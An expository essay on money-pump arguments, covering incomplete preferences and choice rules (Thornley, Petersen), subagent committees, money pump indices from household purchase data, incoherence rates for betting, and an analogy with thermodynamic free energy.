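In the Upfront Money Pump, every recommended choice ended the trading, so doubts about self-trust didn't affect it. This pump lacks that feature, since she might rationally refuse the second offer. Gustafsson deals with those doubts by elimination. Suppose she could rationally refuse the first three offers. She would still trust her own judgement at the fourth, so Precaution would make the third refusal irrational, which contradicts the supposition. Now suppose she could rationally refuse only the first two. She would then take the album at the third, so Precaution would make the first refusal irrational, which is again a contradiction. In the only remaining case, just the first refusal is rational. She would then have to pay $2 at the second offer, and she would have done better to pay $1 at the first. So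 refusing the first offer is irrational, and no step relies on her trusting herself after a mistake.

### Remembering what one turned down

Thornley answers with a policy for choosing across gaps in which an agent who has turned down an option never later chooses anything she considers strictly worse than it. If the woman swaps the egg for the album, she will not then pay a dollar to swap back, because that would leave her with the egg minus a dollar, which is worse to her than the egg she turned down.

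He argues that following this policy never requires her to act against a preference, given three conditions:

1. Her strict preferences are transitive.
2. She knows in advance what she will be offered.
3. She can use backward induction.

Suppose she gives up X for a later choice between Y and Z. Because she looks ahead, she does this only if at least one of them is not worse than X. The policy could conflict with her preferences only if she prefers Y to Z and the policy rules out Y as worse than X. But then Z would also be worse than X, by transitivity, and she would not have given X up. The same reasoning extends to larger decision trees.

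The policy changes the outcome of the Precaution Money Pump. If the woman refuses to pay $1, she will not later pay $2 for the same result, and if she refuses the album, she will not later pay a dollar for it. Refusing the first offer can therefore lead only to the egg or the album, without payment. She prefers the egg to the egg minus $1, and she does not prefer the egg minus $1 to the album. Since refusing can bring her something better and nothing worse, the cautious reasoning that led her to pay in Gustafsson's analysis now leads her to refuse.

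Gustafsson would object that the policy violates separability, because it gives weight to an option she can no longer reach. He rejects a similar proposal, forward induction, under which she assumes her past choices were rational and keeps the album to make sure they were. He argues that the egg she gave up is a sunk cost by the time of the second offer. This objection is weaker here than it was against the resolute agent with the common-ratio preferences, who turns down money she would rather have. The owner of the album has no preference to override, and something other than preference must settle her choice. Under separability, she may keep the album every time, though she doesn't have to.

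Even if the policy is irrational by Gustafsson's standard, it may serve Thornley's purpose. It lets an agent keep the gaps in her preferences without losing anything, which is what matters for Thornley's question of whether capable AI systems will end up with complete preferences.

His first condition still needs a defence, since Gustafsson's argument for transitivity of strict preference assumes Completeness. Imagine an agent who prefers A to B and B to C but has a gap between A and C. If she takes C, a dealer will let her pay a penny to swap it for B and another penny to swap B for A. She foresees that taking C would leave her with A minus two pennies, so she takes A at the outset, and would pay a penny to do so. Without the later trades, she might have taken C. She is therefore willing to pay to avoid having more options, which looks irrational, as Thornley agreed when a commenter raised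 the case. But she never ends up with anything worse than another option she could have had, so her behaviour is not dominated.

### Petersen's choice rule

Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, formalizes the idea as a rule and proves more about it. He distinguishes two kinds of safety. An agent is unexploitable if her preferences never require her to take a sure loss. She is opportunistic if she also never takes a sure loss, or passes up a sure gain, when her preferences merely permit it.

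Petersen assumes only that his agents are Suzumura consistent, not that their preferences are fully transitive. This condition is identical to Gustafsson's Strong Acyclicity. An agent meets it exactly when the gaps in her preferences can be filled in to make them complete and transitive. Gustafsson's argument for Strong Acyclicity does not assume Completeness, so anyone who accepts that argument can apply it to agents with gaps to support Petersen's assumption.

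The rule, called Dynamic Strong Maximality, has two steps:

1. Of the plans still available, discard every plan that is strictly worse than another. Then discard any remaining plan that the agent considers exactly as good as a discarded one.
2. Of the plans that are left, discard any that was strictly worse than another acceptable plan at an earlier point. Follow any of the rest.

In the Single-Souring Money Pump, the plan to swap the egg for the album and then pay to swap back is worse from the start than keeping the egg. Once the woman has the album, this plan passes the first step because keeping the egg is no longer an option, but the second step rules it out. The second step only breaks ties, so it never makes her choose against her preferences.

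Petersen proves that the rule makes both naive and sophisticated choosers opportunistic. The proof for naive choosers assumes that the probability of an event does not depend on what the agent plans to do after it. The proof for sophisticated choosers doesn't need this assumption. Sophisticated choosers handle ties by splitting the decision tree into one version for each option they might pick and comparing the results. Applying only the first step would not protect them, because backward induction compares options locally and can miss a better plan elsewhere in the tree. For resolute choosers, the result follows almost immediately because they pick a good plan at the start and carry it out.

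A naive chooser is safe here because Petersen's agents satisfy every requirement of expected utility except completeness, unlike the earlier chooser with the common-ratio preferences, who paid for two swaps that left her worse off. Petersen describes each agent by a set of utility functions, all of which weigh outcomes by probability in the usual way. His results therefore show that gaps in preferences need not cause losses on their own, but they don't cover agents who violate Independence.

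### Whether the gaps close over time

A rule that depends on past choices may gradually turn gaps into something like preferences, a worry Petersen calls trammelling. Suppose the woman chooses the album over the egg, believing that this is her last choice, and a dealer then unexpectedly offers to swap it for the egg minus a dollar. She has a gap between the two, but the rule makes her keep the album, just as if she preferred it. A commenter on *Why Not Subagents?*, an online essay by John Wentworth and David Lorell, suggested that Thornley's approach completes an agent's preferences like this, one decision at a time. Thornley accepted that the agent moves in that direction, but replied that she would need to face a very wide range of choices before her preferences were complete, which might take a very long time or never happen.

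Petersen denies that any trammelling occurs for an agent who knows her whole decision tree. He imagines a hungry and thirsty mule that cannot compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water, each five metres away in a different direction. Once the mule sets off, an observer can predict where it will end up. But it could have gone either way, and its preferences have not changed.

Wentworth objects in comments on Petersen's article that this only moves the completion to the beginning. The agent picks a plan at the start and from then on acts as if she had complete preferences that favour it. If the aim is to predict or control what she does, her behaviour matters more than the plans she might have picked. Petersen replies with a choice among A, a slightly better version A⁺, and B, where the agent has a gap between B and each of the others. She picks B. If she faced the same options again, she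 might pick A⁺, so anyone who inferred that she prefers B to A⁺ could make a false prediction.

This reply is right about a fresh choice, but it doesn't help someone observing an agent partway through a long plan. A complete ranking may predict everything the agent does until the plan ends.

Offers she never imagined need separate treatment, because her plan could not have included them. Petersen considers such offers in decision trees without chance events. If the new offers contain only prospects that were already available, her choices stay as open as before. If they contain new prospects, some gaps can close, as with the unexpected dealer. But suppose all the prospects fall into classes, with every pair comparable within a class and no pair comparable across classes. Then her choice stays open between at least as many prospects as there are classes.

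The egg and the album show how restrictive that supposition is. If no sum of money could make the woman prefer one to the other, her options would fall into two classes, and she would remain free to choose between the best available egg and the best available album. But she would probably prefer the egg with a million dollars to the album. That option is then comparable with both the egg and the album, which are not comparable with each other, so her options do not fall into separate classes. Under Petersen's more general result, she can still choose among mutually incomparable options, as long as none of them is worse than some other prospect.

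It is also unclear why an agent would keep her gaps if she could fill them. An agent who prefers the egg to the album has a reason to resist reversing that preference, because she would later pick the album when she now wants the egg, but an agent with a gap between the two has no such reason to resist filling it. In his replies to comments on the essay, Thornley called this a serious limitation that he did not yet know how to overcome.

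### Several utility functions at once

An agent with gaps has no single utility function, but she may have several. In 2004 the economists Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok showed that preferences that satisfy Transitivity, Independence and a form of Continuity, but perhaps not Completeness, correspond to a set U of utility functions. For all prospects X and Y,

X ≿ Y if and only if Σ p_X(o)·u(o) ≥ Σ p_Y(o)·u(o) for every u in U.

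The agent prefers X to Y when every function ranks X at least as high as Y and at least one ranks it higher. When one function ranks X higher and another ranks Y higher, she has a preferential gap between them. Aumann had earlier shown how to find a single function that ranks X above Y whenever she strictly prefers X. If she maximized that function, she would never choose against a preference, but the function would also rank options between which she has no preference.

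This picture supports Gustafsson's assumption that a gap remains after small losses on both sides. If one function ranks the egg strictly higher and another the album, a small enough loss to either item won't reverse either ranking. The approach also extends to cases where the probabilities are not given. For these cases, Nau's *The shape of incomplete preferences* derives a convex set of expected utilities, in which the value of an outcome may depend on the state of the world.

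Incomplete preferences cause trouble when outcomes involve risk. Lederman describes a consumer who could gain four apples and lose two oranges, or gain four oranges and lose two apples. She has a gap between each trade and what she already has. A fair coin will decide which trade she gets, so on average she gains one apple and one orange, which she would certainly like. Suppose one of her utility functions counts an apple as 3 and an orange as 1, and the other does the reverse. The two trades are worth 10 and −2 by one function, and −2 and 10 by the other. The coin toss is worth 4 by both, so she should prefer it to keeping what she has.

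But whichever way the coin lands, she will have something she does not prefer to her original fruit. Lederman proposes a principle called Negative Dominance, which says that an agent should prefer one lottery to another only if she prefers some outcome of the first to some outcome of the second. He proves that this principle conflicts with Independence when the outcomes are rich enough and the preference gaps have a natural structure, and he develops a theory that keeps Negative Dominance and gives up Independence.

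That theory has a drawback when the consumer faces two such tosses. There is an even chance that they land differently, which would leave her with two more apples and two more oranges. She prefers this outcome to what she has, so Negative Dominance permits her to prefer the pair of tosses, but not either toss by itself.

A related dispute concerns two closed boxes. A coin toss has put the egg in one and the album in the other, and someone adds a dollar to the left box. The left box now gives the woman the same chances as the right one, but of slightly better prizes. However the coin landed, though, she is comparing an egg with an album, and the extra dollar isn't enough to make her prefer one to the other. *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* (Francis and Gustafsson, 2025) argues that she should prefer the left box. Lederman's theory implies the same, because the egg with a dollar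 is better than the egg alone.

### A committee that refuses free gains

We can naturally think of the utility functions as members of a committee, each with a veto. In "Why Subagents?", Wentworth argued that any unexploitable system with incomplete preferences can be viewed this way. He had markets in mind, where a trade happens only if every party to it agrees. A committee that accepts only trades its members all prefer can never return to an option it has traded away, since each trade makes every member better off. It also avoids the Single-Souring Money Pump, because it never swaps the egg for the album.

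The veto is an addition to the theorem. The set of utility functions describes which prospects the agent prefers, while the veto tells her to keep what she has whenever she prefers neither option. Wentworth later concluded that such a committee does pursue dominated strategies. *Why Not Subagents?*, which he wrote with Lorell, credits the argument to Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In its main example, John and David share a pizza and value three of the possible toppings as follows:

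| Topping | John | David |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |

Suppose they have a mushroom pizza. Someone offers to swap it for anchovy, and if they accept, someone else will swap the anchovy for pepperoni. John vetoes the first swap because he likes anchovy less than mushroom. They keep the mushroom pizza, although both prefer pepperoni. They have followed a dominated strategy, but this is not exploitation in Gustafsson's sense, because nobody has taken anything from them.

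They could avoid this with a contract in which John gives up his veto on the first swap and David gives up his on the second. The contract is harder to agree on if the two offers come separately. Suppose they start with mushroom on 50 evenings and anchovy on another 50. On 10 of the mushroom evenings they can swap for anchovy, and on 40 of the anchovy evenings they can swap for pepperoni. The table gives the number of evenings with each topping and the average value to each of them.

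| Arrangement | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | John | David |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep their vetoes | 50 | 50 | 0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Both give them up | 40 | 20 | 40 | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| John gives his up; David does so with probability 1/4 | 40 | 50 | 10 | 1.6 | 2.1 |

David would reject the second arrangement. The third, in which the figures are expected values, makes both of them better off. Wentworth and Lorell use randomization in the same way to keep the expected amount of anchovy constant while exchanging some mushroom for pepperoni. They argue that a similar contract is available whenever a system prefers one option to another and has a gap between each of those and a third option. The egg, the egg with a dollar and the album fit this pattern. Systems without this pattern already behave as if they had a single utility function, so Wentworth and Lorell conclude that only utility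 maximizers have no reason to change.

The geometry behind Wald's theorem shows that, if John and David can randomise, any arrangement that neither can improve on without harming the other maximizes some weighted average of their utilities. The third arrangement does so with a weight of 1/3 on John and 2/3 on David. With these weights, mushroom is worth 4/3, while anchovy and pepperoni are both worth 7/3. An agent with this single utility function would always swap mushroom for anchovy and would be content to swap anchovy for pepperoni some of the time.

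Thornley replies in a comment on the essay that the committee loses out because of its veto and its failure to look ahead. An agent with the same preference gaps could instead rule out any sequence of trades if another available sequence is at least as good by all her utility functions and better by at least one. He calls this the Caprice Rule, and it includes his earlier policy and also covers missed gains. If an agent following the rule is offered the two swaps in succession, she sees that she can reach pepperoni and does not settle for mushroom. She needs no contract, and she can still choose either anchovy or mushroom when no further trades follow.

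An agent who cannot look ahead would miss out on the pepperoni without knowing it, so the loss would give her no reason to change her preferences. The argument for completion therefore needs someone with foresight, such as a designer, to set the preferences of an agent who lacks it. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that this is odd, and suggest that evolution or AI training could take the designer's place.

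Even a designer might gain nothing by fixing the agent's choice in advance. Thornley imagines two equally likely situations. In one, an agent who chooses A misses a chance to get A⁺ by way of B. In the other, an agent who chooses B misses a chance to get B⁺ by way of A. If a short-sighted agent chooses A with probability p, her chance of missing out is 0.5·p + 0.5·(1−p), which is 0.5 whatever p is. Fixing her choice would help only if the designer thought one situation more likely than the other. The committee argument also assumes, as its authors note, that the members have the same beliefs about future offers.

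Soares and Wentworth disagreed about how far real groups can capture such gains. In Wentworth's example, a market of two traders, Alice and Bob, receives two offers. Under the first, Alice would lose a pepper and Bob would gain two mushrooms. Under the second, Alice would gain three peppers and Bob would lose two mushrooms. Alice refuses the first and Bob refuses the second, although the two offers together would leave them with two extra peppers. Soares answered that sensible traders would accept both, and Alice would then give Bob a pepper, leaving each one pepper better off. He added that if the rules prevented side payments, the traders would look for a way around them.

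Alice and Bob's utility functions do not determine how to divide the gain, so they need some shared idea of what is fair. They also need to communicate and to trust each other to pay. Wentworth pointed out that the pancreas and the thalamus do not make side deals over the body's energy supply, and that participants in financial markets often coordinate badly. Soares accepted that many existing systems are worse at taking sure gains than at avoiding money pumps, but he expected sufficiently capable AI systems to take such gains.

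## Measuring how much an agent can lose

An agent who would lose a cent to a dealer and one who would lose her savings are both exploitable. To measure the difference, let w(i,j) be the most an agent will pay, in dollars, to swap option i for option j. If w(i,j) is negative, she will swap only if someone pays her. Each price is for one swap considered on its own, so the sum of the prices is what a dealer could take from a myopic agent. An agent who looks ahead may lose less, as the scholar did when her first refusal ended the dean's offers.

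### Prices around a cycle

Suppose an agent will pay $5 to swap A for B, pay $4 to swap B for C, and accept $6 to swap C for A. A dealer who makes all three trades with her collects $9 and pays out $6, so he gains $3 and can then repeat the trades.

She prefers C to B and B to A, so her ranking of the three options contains no cycle. But the amounts she would pay to switch between them are inconsistent, as we can see by counting money as part of the outcome. She is indifferent between A with $10 and B with $5, between B with $5 and C with $1, and between C with $1 and A with $7. Transitivity would make her indifferent between A with $10 and A with $7, but she prefers the extra $3.

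If she will reverse any swap at the same price, we can split her prices into a consistent part and a cyclic part:

| Swap | Price | Consistent part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| B to C | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| C to A | −6 | −7 | 1 |
| Total | 3 | 0 | 3 |

The consistent part is made up of differences between the utilities u(A) = 0, u(B) = 4 and u(C) = 7. These differences sum to zero around any cycle, so all of the dealer's profit comes from the cyclic part.

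Each option's utility is the average price of swapping into it from every option, counting zero for the option itself. The averages are (0 − 5 − 6)/3 = −11/3 for A, 1/3 for B and 10/3 for C. Adding 11/3 to each gives utilities of 0, 4 and 7. Only these utilities, or these with a constant added, minimize the sum of squared errors.

*Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (2008) uses this kind of split to turn comparisons between pairs into an overall ranking, such as a ranking of six films. The size of the cyclic part shows how far to trust the ranking.

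### When no cycle makes a profit

With finitely many options, no cycle has a positive total if and only if there is a function u such that, for every pair of options,

w(i,j) ≤ u(j) − u(i).

Mathematicians and physicists both call u a potential. The condition means that she never pays more for a swap than the resulting increase in her utility, measured in dollars.

One direction of the proof is short. If such a u exists, the utilities on the right cancel when we add up the inequalities around a cycle, so the total on the left is at most zero.

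For the other direction, suppose no cycle has a positive total. Fix a starting option, and let u(j) be the most she would pay in total along any route from there to j. This maximum exists because going round a cycle never raises the total. If she takes the route to i with the largest total and then swaps i for j, she pays u(i) + w(i,j). This is one of the routes to j, so u(j) ≥ u(i) + w(i,j), which is the inequality we wanted.

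If she buys and sells at the same price, the inequality holds in both directions, and u is fixed except for an added constant. But people often ask more for a thing than they would pay for it. Suppose she will pay at most $3 to swap A for B, and wants at least $5 to swap back. A dealer who takes her from A to B and back loses $2. Any u that puts B between $3 and $5 above A satisfies the condition, so more than one utility function is consistent with her being safe from pumping. If someone offers to trade at $4, she keeps whichever option she has, like the owner of the egg or the album.

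All of this assumes that value is additive in money, so that option j together with m dollars is worth u(j) + m to her. Her prices then stay the same however much she has already paid. This is reasonable for small sums, but it can't hold if she keeps going around the cycle, because she would eventually run out of money.

### Exchange rates

The same result describes currency markets if we replace prices with the logarithms of exchange rates. Let w(i,j) be the logarithm of the number of units of currency j that one unit of currency i buys. When a trader goes round a cycle, the rates multiply, so their logarithms add. If the total is positive, she ends with more than she started with, so here the profit goes to the person making the swaps.

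Suppose a dollar buys 0.90 euros, a euro buys 0.85 pounds and a pound buys 1.35 dollars. One dollar becomes 0.90·0.85·1.35 ≈ 1.033 dollars. The natural logarithms of the rates sum to −0.105 − 0.163 + 0.300 = 0.032. There is no arbitrage if and only if some u satisfies the inequality for every pair. If there is no spread between buying and selling rates, u(j) is the logarithm of how many units of j a dollar buys.

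*Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* applies this to rates between seven currencies from Yahoo! and finds no profitable triangle, within the limits of the computer's precision. Because every pair of currencies had a rate, any longer cycle can be split into triangles, so no longer cycle was profitable either. If some pairs had no rate, a longer cycle could have made a profit even though every triangle balanced. The agreement is so exact that it suggests someone calculated the rates from one another, so the example is more useful for showing the arithmetic than for testing whether the market allows arbitrage.

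### The money pump index

Researchers rarely know a person's swap prices, but her purchases put lower limits on them. Suppose a shopper buys one apple and two pears in a week when apples cost $1 and pears $2. In another week the prices are reversed, and she buys two apples and one pear. Each basket costs $5 when she buys it, and the other would have cost $4. She paid $1 more to get the first basket instead of the second in one week, and $1 more to get the second instead of the first in the other week. An arbitrageur who bought each basket at $4 and sold it to her at $5 would make $2 in total.

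Echenique, Lee and Shum (2011), in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, divide this profit by what the shopper spent. If p_k is the list of prices at purchase k and x_k is the basket she bought, the money pump index of a cycle of n purchases is

Σ p_k·(x_k − x_{k+1}) / Σ p_k·x_k,

where the basket after the last is the first. The shopper's index is 2/10, or 20 per cent. Without the division, a household that spent ten times as much on the same pattern of purchases would look ten times less rational.

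The index applies only to cycles that violate the generalized axiom of revealed preference. A purchase reveals a preference for the chosen basket over every other basket that would have cost no more. The axiom forbids a cycle of these preferences in which at least one rejected basket was strictly cheaper than the basket chosen over it.

Echenique and colleagues computed the index from checkout records of food purchases by 494 households in a Midwestern American city between 1991 and 1993. They grouped the purchases into 26 four-week periods and found that 396 households violated the axiom. The average index was about 6 per cent, or $12.80 on the average monthly food bill of $213, and few households exceeded 10 per cent.

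The 6 per cent is a share of spending within the violating cycles, not of a household's total spending. The violating households averaged about three violations each, out of 325 pairs of periods. If each violation involved two different months, an arbitrageur would collect roughly $77 from two years' spending of about $5,500, or 1.4 per cent.

Some or all of these violations may come from errors in the data. The records gave shelf prices, but some shoppers used coupons and paid less. Assuming that the errors varied as much as the coupon discounts did, Echenique and colleagues could not reject the hypothesis that every household was rational. Their test is lenient by design, but they had to cut the assumed errors to a fifth before it rejected rationality for about 5 per cent of the violations. The test also assumes, again, that value is additive in money, so that an extra dollar is worth the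 same to a household in every period.

Finding few violations would not have proved much either. When Echenique and colleagues simulated households that divided the same budgets at random, only three or four out of 494 violated the axiom. Random spending can look consistent because a violation requires particular combinations of prices and baskets.

The index was higher for older, poorer, less educated and smaller households, although only the differences by income and household size were significant at the 5 per cent level. It may not measure a general trait. In *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) found no correlation between how consistently people chose in a Chinese supermarket and how consistently they made risky choices in an experiment, whichever of four indices they used.

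One of those indices, which goes back to the economist Sydney Afriat, measures how much of each budget we must disregard to remove the violations. It can disagree sharply with the money pump index, because it depends only on the smallest proportional saving in a cycle, while the money pump index adds up all the savings. In an example adapted from Echenique and colleagues, a shopper makes three purchases that form a cycle. The first two cost 10 cents each, and each time the next basket in the cycle would have cost the same. In the third she spends $1 when the next basket would have cost 1 cent. The arbitrageur makes 99 cents out of $1.20, so the money pump index is 82.5 per cent. Afriat's index shows no waste, because disregarding any fraction of the first two budgets, however small, breaks the cycle.

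Most households have several cycles, and Echenique and colleagues summarise them by their mean or median. Because 26 periods allow about 4.4 × 10²⁵ possible cycles, they checked only those of two, three or four purchases. *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index* (Kader 2026) avoids this limit by sampling. It represents the purchases as points in a network, randomly draws small sets of cycles from which all the others can be built, and weights each cycle to correct for how often it turns up. The results for the same households are close to the original ones, so leaving out the longer cycles seems to have made little difference.

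When the score is an average over violating cycles, a shopper can get a worse score by making fewer mistakes, and better computation doesn't remove this drawback. In an example of Kader's, three purchases contain three violating cycles with indices of 25, 12.5 and 20 per cent, which average 19.2 per cent. Without the mildest cycle, the average would be 22.5 per cent.

### The most an arbitrageur could take

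*Revealed preference with optimal transport* (Lanier, Polisson and Quah, 2026), the source of the two-basket example, measures the total instead. An arbitrageur sells the shopper every basket she bought, at the prices she paid. He buys the same baskets at the same sets of prices, but in whichever order costs him least. His profit is the total money pump. In Kader's example, the best order saves him $7 out of $35.

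Finding the best order is an optimal transport problem, which involves matching suppliers to customers, such as bakeries to cafés, at the lowest total cost. Here, the arbitrageur matches baskets to dates, and each date has its own prices.

The total is zero exactly when the purchases satisfy cyclical monotonicity, which means that no cycle of them has a positive total. To connect this with the earlier result, let w(i,j) be how much more basket j cost than basket i would have cost on the date the shopper bought j. Cyclical monotonicity then holds if and only if some u satisfies w(i,j) ≤ u(j) − u(i) for every pair. With such a u, each purchase gave her the largest possible difference between utility and cost, which makes her what economists call a quasilinear utility maximizer.

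If the total is positive, no such u exists, but we can measure how far she fell short under the u that fits best. Lanier and colleagues prove that her smallest possible total shortfall over all purchases equals the total money pump. On each date she could have bought the basket the arbitrageur bought, so under any u her shortfall is at least what she would have gained by doing so. When we add up these gains, the utilities cancel because both of them bought the same baskets overall, so her total shortfall is at least the arbitrageur's profit.

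The agent's shortfall can be as small as the arbitrageur's profit because his own purchases contain no money pump. If they did, he could have made the same purchases in a cheaper order. There is therefore a utility function u under which each of his purchases is the best available on its date, and measured by u, her shortfall is exactly his profit.

This measure is stricter than the money pump index. Suppose a shopper buys ten tins of coffee at $2 each in one month and four tins at $1 each in the next. Buying four tins first and ten later would have saved her $6, so the total money pump is $6. But she has not violated the generalized axiom, because the $4 she spent in the second month would not have bought ten tins. If she was short of money that month, an ordinary utility function can explain her purchases. The total money pump counts the $6 as waste because it assumes that a dollar is worth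 the same to her in both months.

The total is also in dollars, so it rises with the number of purchases and the size of the budget. To study the long run, Lanier and colleagues divide it by the number of periods. If prices and purchases follow a stable random pattern, this average approaches a fixed amount. An arbitrageur who knows only how often each set of prices and each basket occurs can eventually earn as much per period as one who foresees the exact sequence.

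A shopper's purchases may not determine her utilities, even if she wastes nothing. If she buys one unit of a good for $1, the unit must be worth at least $1 to her, but it could be worth any larger amount. Lanier and colleagues show how to compute the highest and lowest possible difference in utility between any two baskets. These bounds get closer together as purchases accumulate. If the purchases cover a connected range of baskets without gaps, in the long run they determine her utilities up to an added constant.

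### Rates of incoherence

The sure loss from a set of bets also grows with the stakes. The agent with credence 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain loses $0.20 when the tickets pay $1 and $20 when they pay $100. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (1998), in *Two Measures of Incoherence*, divide the sure loss either by the amount the agent puts at risk or by the amount her opponent does. *Measures of incoherence* (2002) also considers dividing by a neutral amount, which for a simple ticket is the prize. With several bets, the divisor can be the sum of these amounts or only the largest.

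The rate of incoherence is the highest ratio the opponent can reach by choosing the stakes. In the weather example he does best by selling her equal numbers of both tickets, which gives six possible rates:

| Sure loss divided by | Sum over the two bets | Larger of the two bets |
|---|---|---|
| The most she could lose on each bet ($0.60) | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| The most he could lose on each bet ($0.40) | 0.25 | 0.50 |
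| The prize on each ticket ($1) | 0.10 | 0.20 |

The same credences can therefore have a rate of 0.1 or 0.5, and a rate means little unless we know the divisor. The opponent may also raise the rate by leaving bets out. Suppose exactly one of three events will happen, and the agent will pay $0.10, $0.80 and $0.70 for $1 tickets on them. If he sells her all three tickets, she loses $0.60 on $3 of prizes, a rate of 0.2. If he leaves out the cheapest ticket, she loses at least $0.50 on $2 of prizes, a rate of at least 0.25.

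When a bet can only lose, dividing by the amount at risk can give a small loss and a large one the same rate. An agent who will pay $1.01 for a certain dollar risks and loses one cent, so her rate is 1. If she will pay $2, she risks and loses a dollar, so her rate is still 1. The neutral measure gives 0.01 in the first case and 1 in the second. But it depends on how we describe the bet. If we double each ticket's price and prize and halve the number of tickets, the rate doubles, although everyone pays and receives the same amounts as before. Schervish and colleagues find the neutral measure better behaved mathematically but know of no practical meaning for it in betting.

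The two neutral rates in the table, 0.1 and 0.2, are also distances from coherence. Moving the two weather prices to the nearest coherent ones changes each by 0.1, for a total of 0.2. The separation argument behind the Dutch book theorem shows that the rates match these distances for any agent who will take either side of a bet at her prices. Losses from Dutch books and distances from coherent credences can therefore coincide under the neutral normalization, although *Measuring the overall incoherence of credence functions* treats them as rival kinds of measure.

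Schervish and colleagues use these rates to examine common statistical methods. Suppose a quantity is either 0 or 1, and a statistician measures it with an instrument whose errors follow a bell curve. With any such instrument, she uses the best test that wrongly rejects 0 only 5 per cent of the time. This test is optimal for someone whose prior probability that the quantity is 0 is 0.76 if the standard deviation of the errors is 1, and 0.67 if it is 2. The instrument's precision is no evidence about the quantity, so the statistician is acting on two inconsistent priors. An opponent who trades on both tests can reach a rate of 0.083 when her loss is divided by the sum of what she could lose on each trade.

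They also examine minimax estimation, which chooses the estimate whose worst expected error is smallest. Using it to estimate a proportion from samples of size one and size four also amounts to using inconsistent priors, and the best trades they found give a rate of 0.0011. The rate for testing at a fixed level is about seventy-five times higher, but the two rates aren't directly comparable because the 0.0011 figure uses the neutral measure.

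## Free energy and arbitrage compared

A dealer who runs a money pump draws money from an agent, somewhat as an engine draws work from a hot body. Free energy is the most work a physical system can yield, and the comparison with it works well for two traders who price the same goods differently. It works badly for an agent with cyclic preferences, which is more like a perpetual motion machine because the dealer can profit from the same cycle of trades repeatedly.

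### Energy, entropy and work

A system's energy, U, changes only through heat and work. Its entropy, S, measures how many microscopic arrangements are compatible with its large-scale properties. When a body at temperature T slowly absorbs a little heat, its entropy rises by the heat divided by T, so the same heat adds more entropy to a cold body than to a hot one. By the second law of thermodynamics, the total entropy of an isolated set of systems never falls.

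An engine that turned all the heat from a hot body into work would lower that body's entropy without raising the entropy of anything else. Total entropy can't fall, so a real engine has to pass some of the heat to something colder and can turn only the rest into work.

For a system in contact with surroundings at temperature T, the limit depends on its free energy,

F = U − TS.

Suppose the system starts and ends at temperature T, absorbs heat Q from the surroundings and does work W.

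1. Energy cannot appear or disappear, so ΔU = Q − W.
2. The surroundings lose entropy Q/T, so the system must gain at least that much. Therefore Q ≤ TΔS.
3. It follows that W = Q − ΔU ≤ TΔS − ΔU = −ΔF.

The work a system does is at most the fall in its free energy. It reaches that limit only if the process is reversible, meaning that total entropy stays the same.

A similar limit applies to a body that starts hotter than its surroundings. Let C be its heat capacity, the energy it gives up for each degree it cools. If it cools from 400 K to the temperature of large surroundings at 300 K, it gives up 100C of energy and loses C·ln(400/300) ≈ 0.2877C of entropy. The surroundings must gain at least that much entropy, which takes 300 × 0.2877C ≈ 86.3C of heat, so at most 13.7C can become work. Once the body reaches 300 K, none of its remaining energy can become work in these surroundings.

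### Two bodies and two exchanges

The next two examples are new calculations, not published results. In the first, an engine runs between two bodies of equal heat capacity C, one at 400 K and the other at 300 K, and exchanges heat with nothing else. It does the most work if total entropy stays the same. Each body's entropy is C times the logarithm of its temperature, plus a constant, so the product of the two temperatures must stay at 120,000 K². When the temperatures meet, both are √120,000 ≈ 346.4 K. The bodies' energy has fallen from 700C to 692.8C, and the engine has done 7.18C of work. If the bodies had touched instead, both would have ended at 350 K and yielded no work.

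The second example uses two constant-product exchanges. Such an exchange holds two goods, here apples and coins, and accepts any trade that leaves the number of apples times the number of coins unchanged. For a small trade, the price per apple is the number of coins it holds divided by the number of apples. Both exchanges hold 100 apples, but one holds 400 coins and the other 300, so the price per apple is 4 coins at the first and 3 at the second.

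With no fees, a trader buys 7.18 apples from the second exchange for 23.2 coins and sells them to the first for 26.8. The first exchange then has 107.2 apples and 373.2 coins, and the second has 92.8 apples and 323.2 coins. An apple now costs 3.48 coins at both, and the trader has made 3.59 coins.

| | Two bodies | Two exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 400 K and 300 K | 4 and 3 coins an apple |
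| At the end | 346.4 K | 3.48 coins an apple |
| Taken out | 7.18C of work | 3.59 coins |
| Unchanged, counting what leaves | Total energy | Total coins and total apples |
| Also unchanged | The sum of the two entropies | Each exchange's own product |

The last row shows why the trader gets less than the heat calculation might suggest. The logarithm of an exchange's apples times its coins behaves like its entropy, and here it stays fixed in each exchange separately. If only the sum of the two logarithms had to stay fixed, the trader could leave each exchange with 100 apples and 346.4 coins and take 7.18 coins. That would require taking coins from the first exchange and putting some of them into the second with no net movement of apples, but an exchange of this kind gives up coins only for apples.

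A closer counterpart of free energy appears when one exchange faces a large outside market. Suppose apples always cost 1 coin in the outside market. The trader buys 100 apples there for 100 coins and sells them for 200 coins to the exchange with 400 coins. The exchange then holds 200 apples and 200 coins, and the value of its holdings at the outside price has fallen from 500 coins to 400. The trader's profit of 100 coins equals that fall, and no other series of trades could have taken more.

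### What closed cycles reveal

Energy and entropy are state functions, so their values depend only on a system's current state, not on how it got there. A quantity that accumulates along a path defines a state function exactly when its total around every closed path is zero. We can then give each state a value by adding up the changes along any route to it from a fixed starting point. If two routes gave different totals, going out by one and back by the other would give a nonzero total around a closed path. By the same reasoning, we can derive utilities from an agent's swap prices when no cycle of swaps has a surplus.

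Heat is not a state function. In a Carnot cycle, the ideal reversible engine cycle, a gas might absorb 400 units of heat at 400 K, give out 300 at 300 K, and do 100 units of work. It ends in its original state after absorbing a net 100 units of heat, so it makes no sense to ask how much heat the gas contains. But dividing each amount by the temperature at which it flowed gives a total of 400/400 − 300/300 = 0, and the state function defined this way is entropy.

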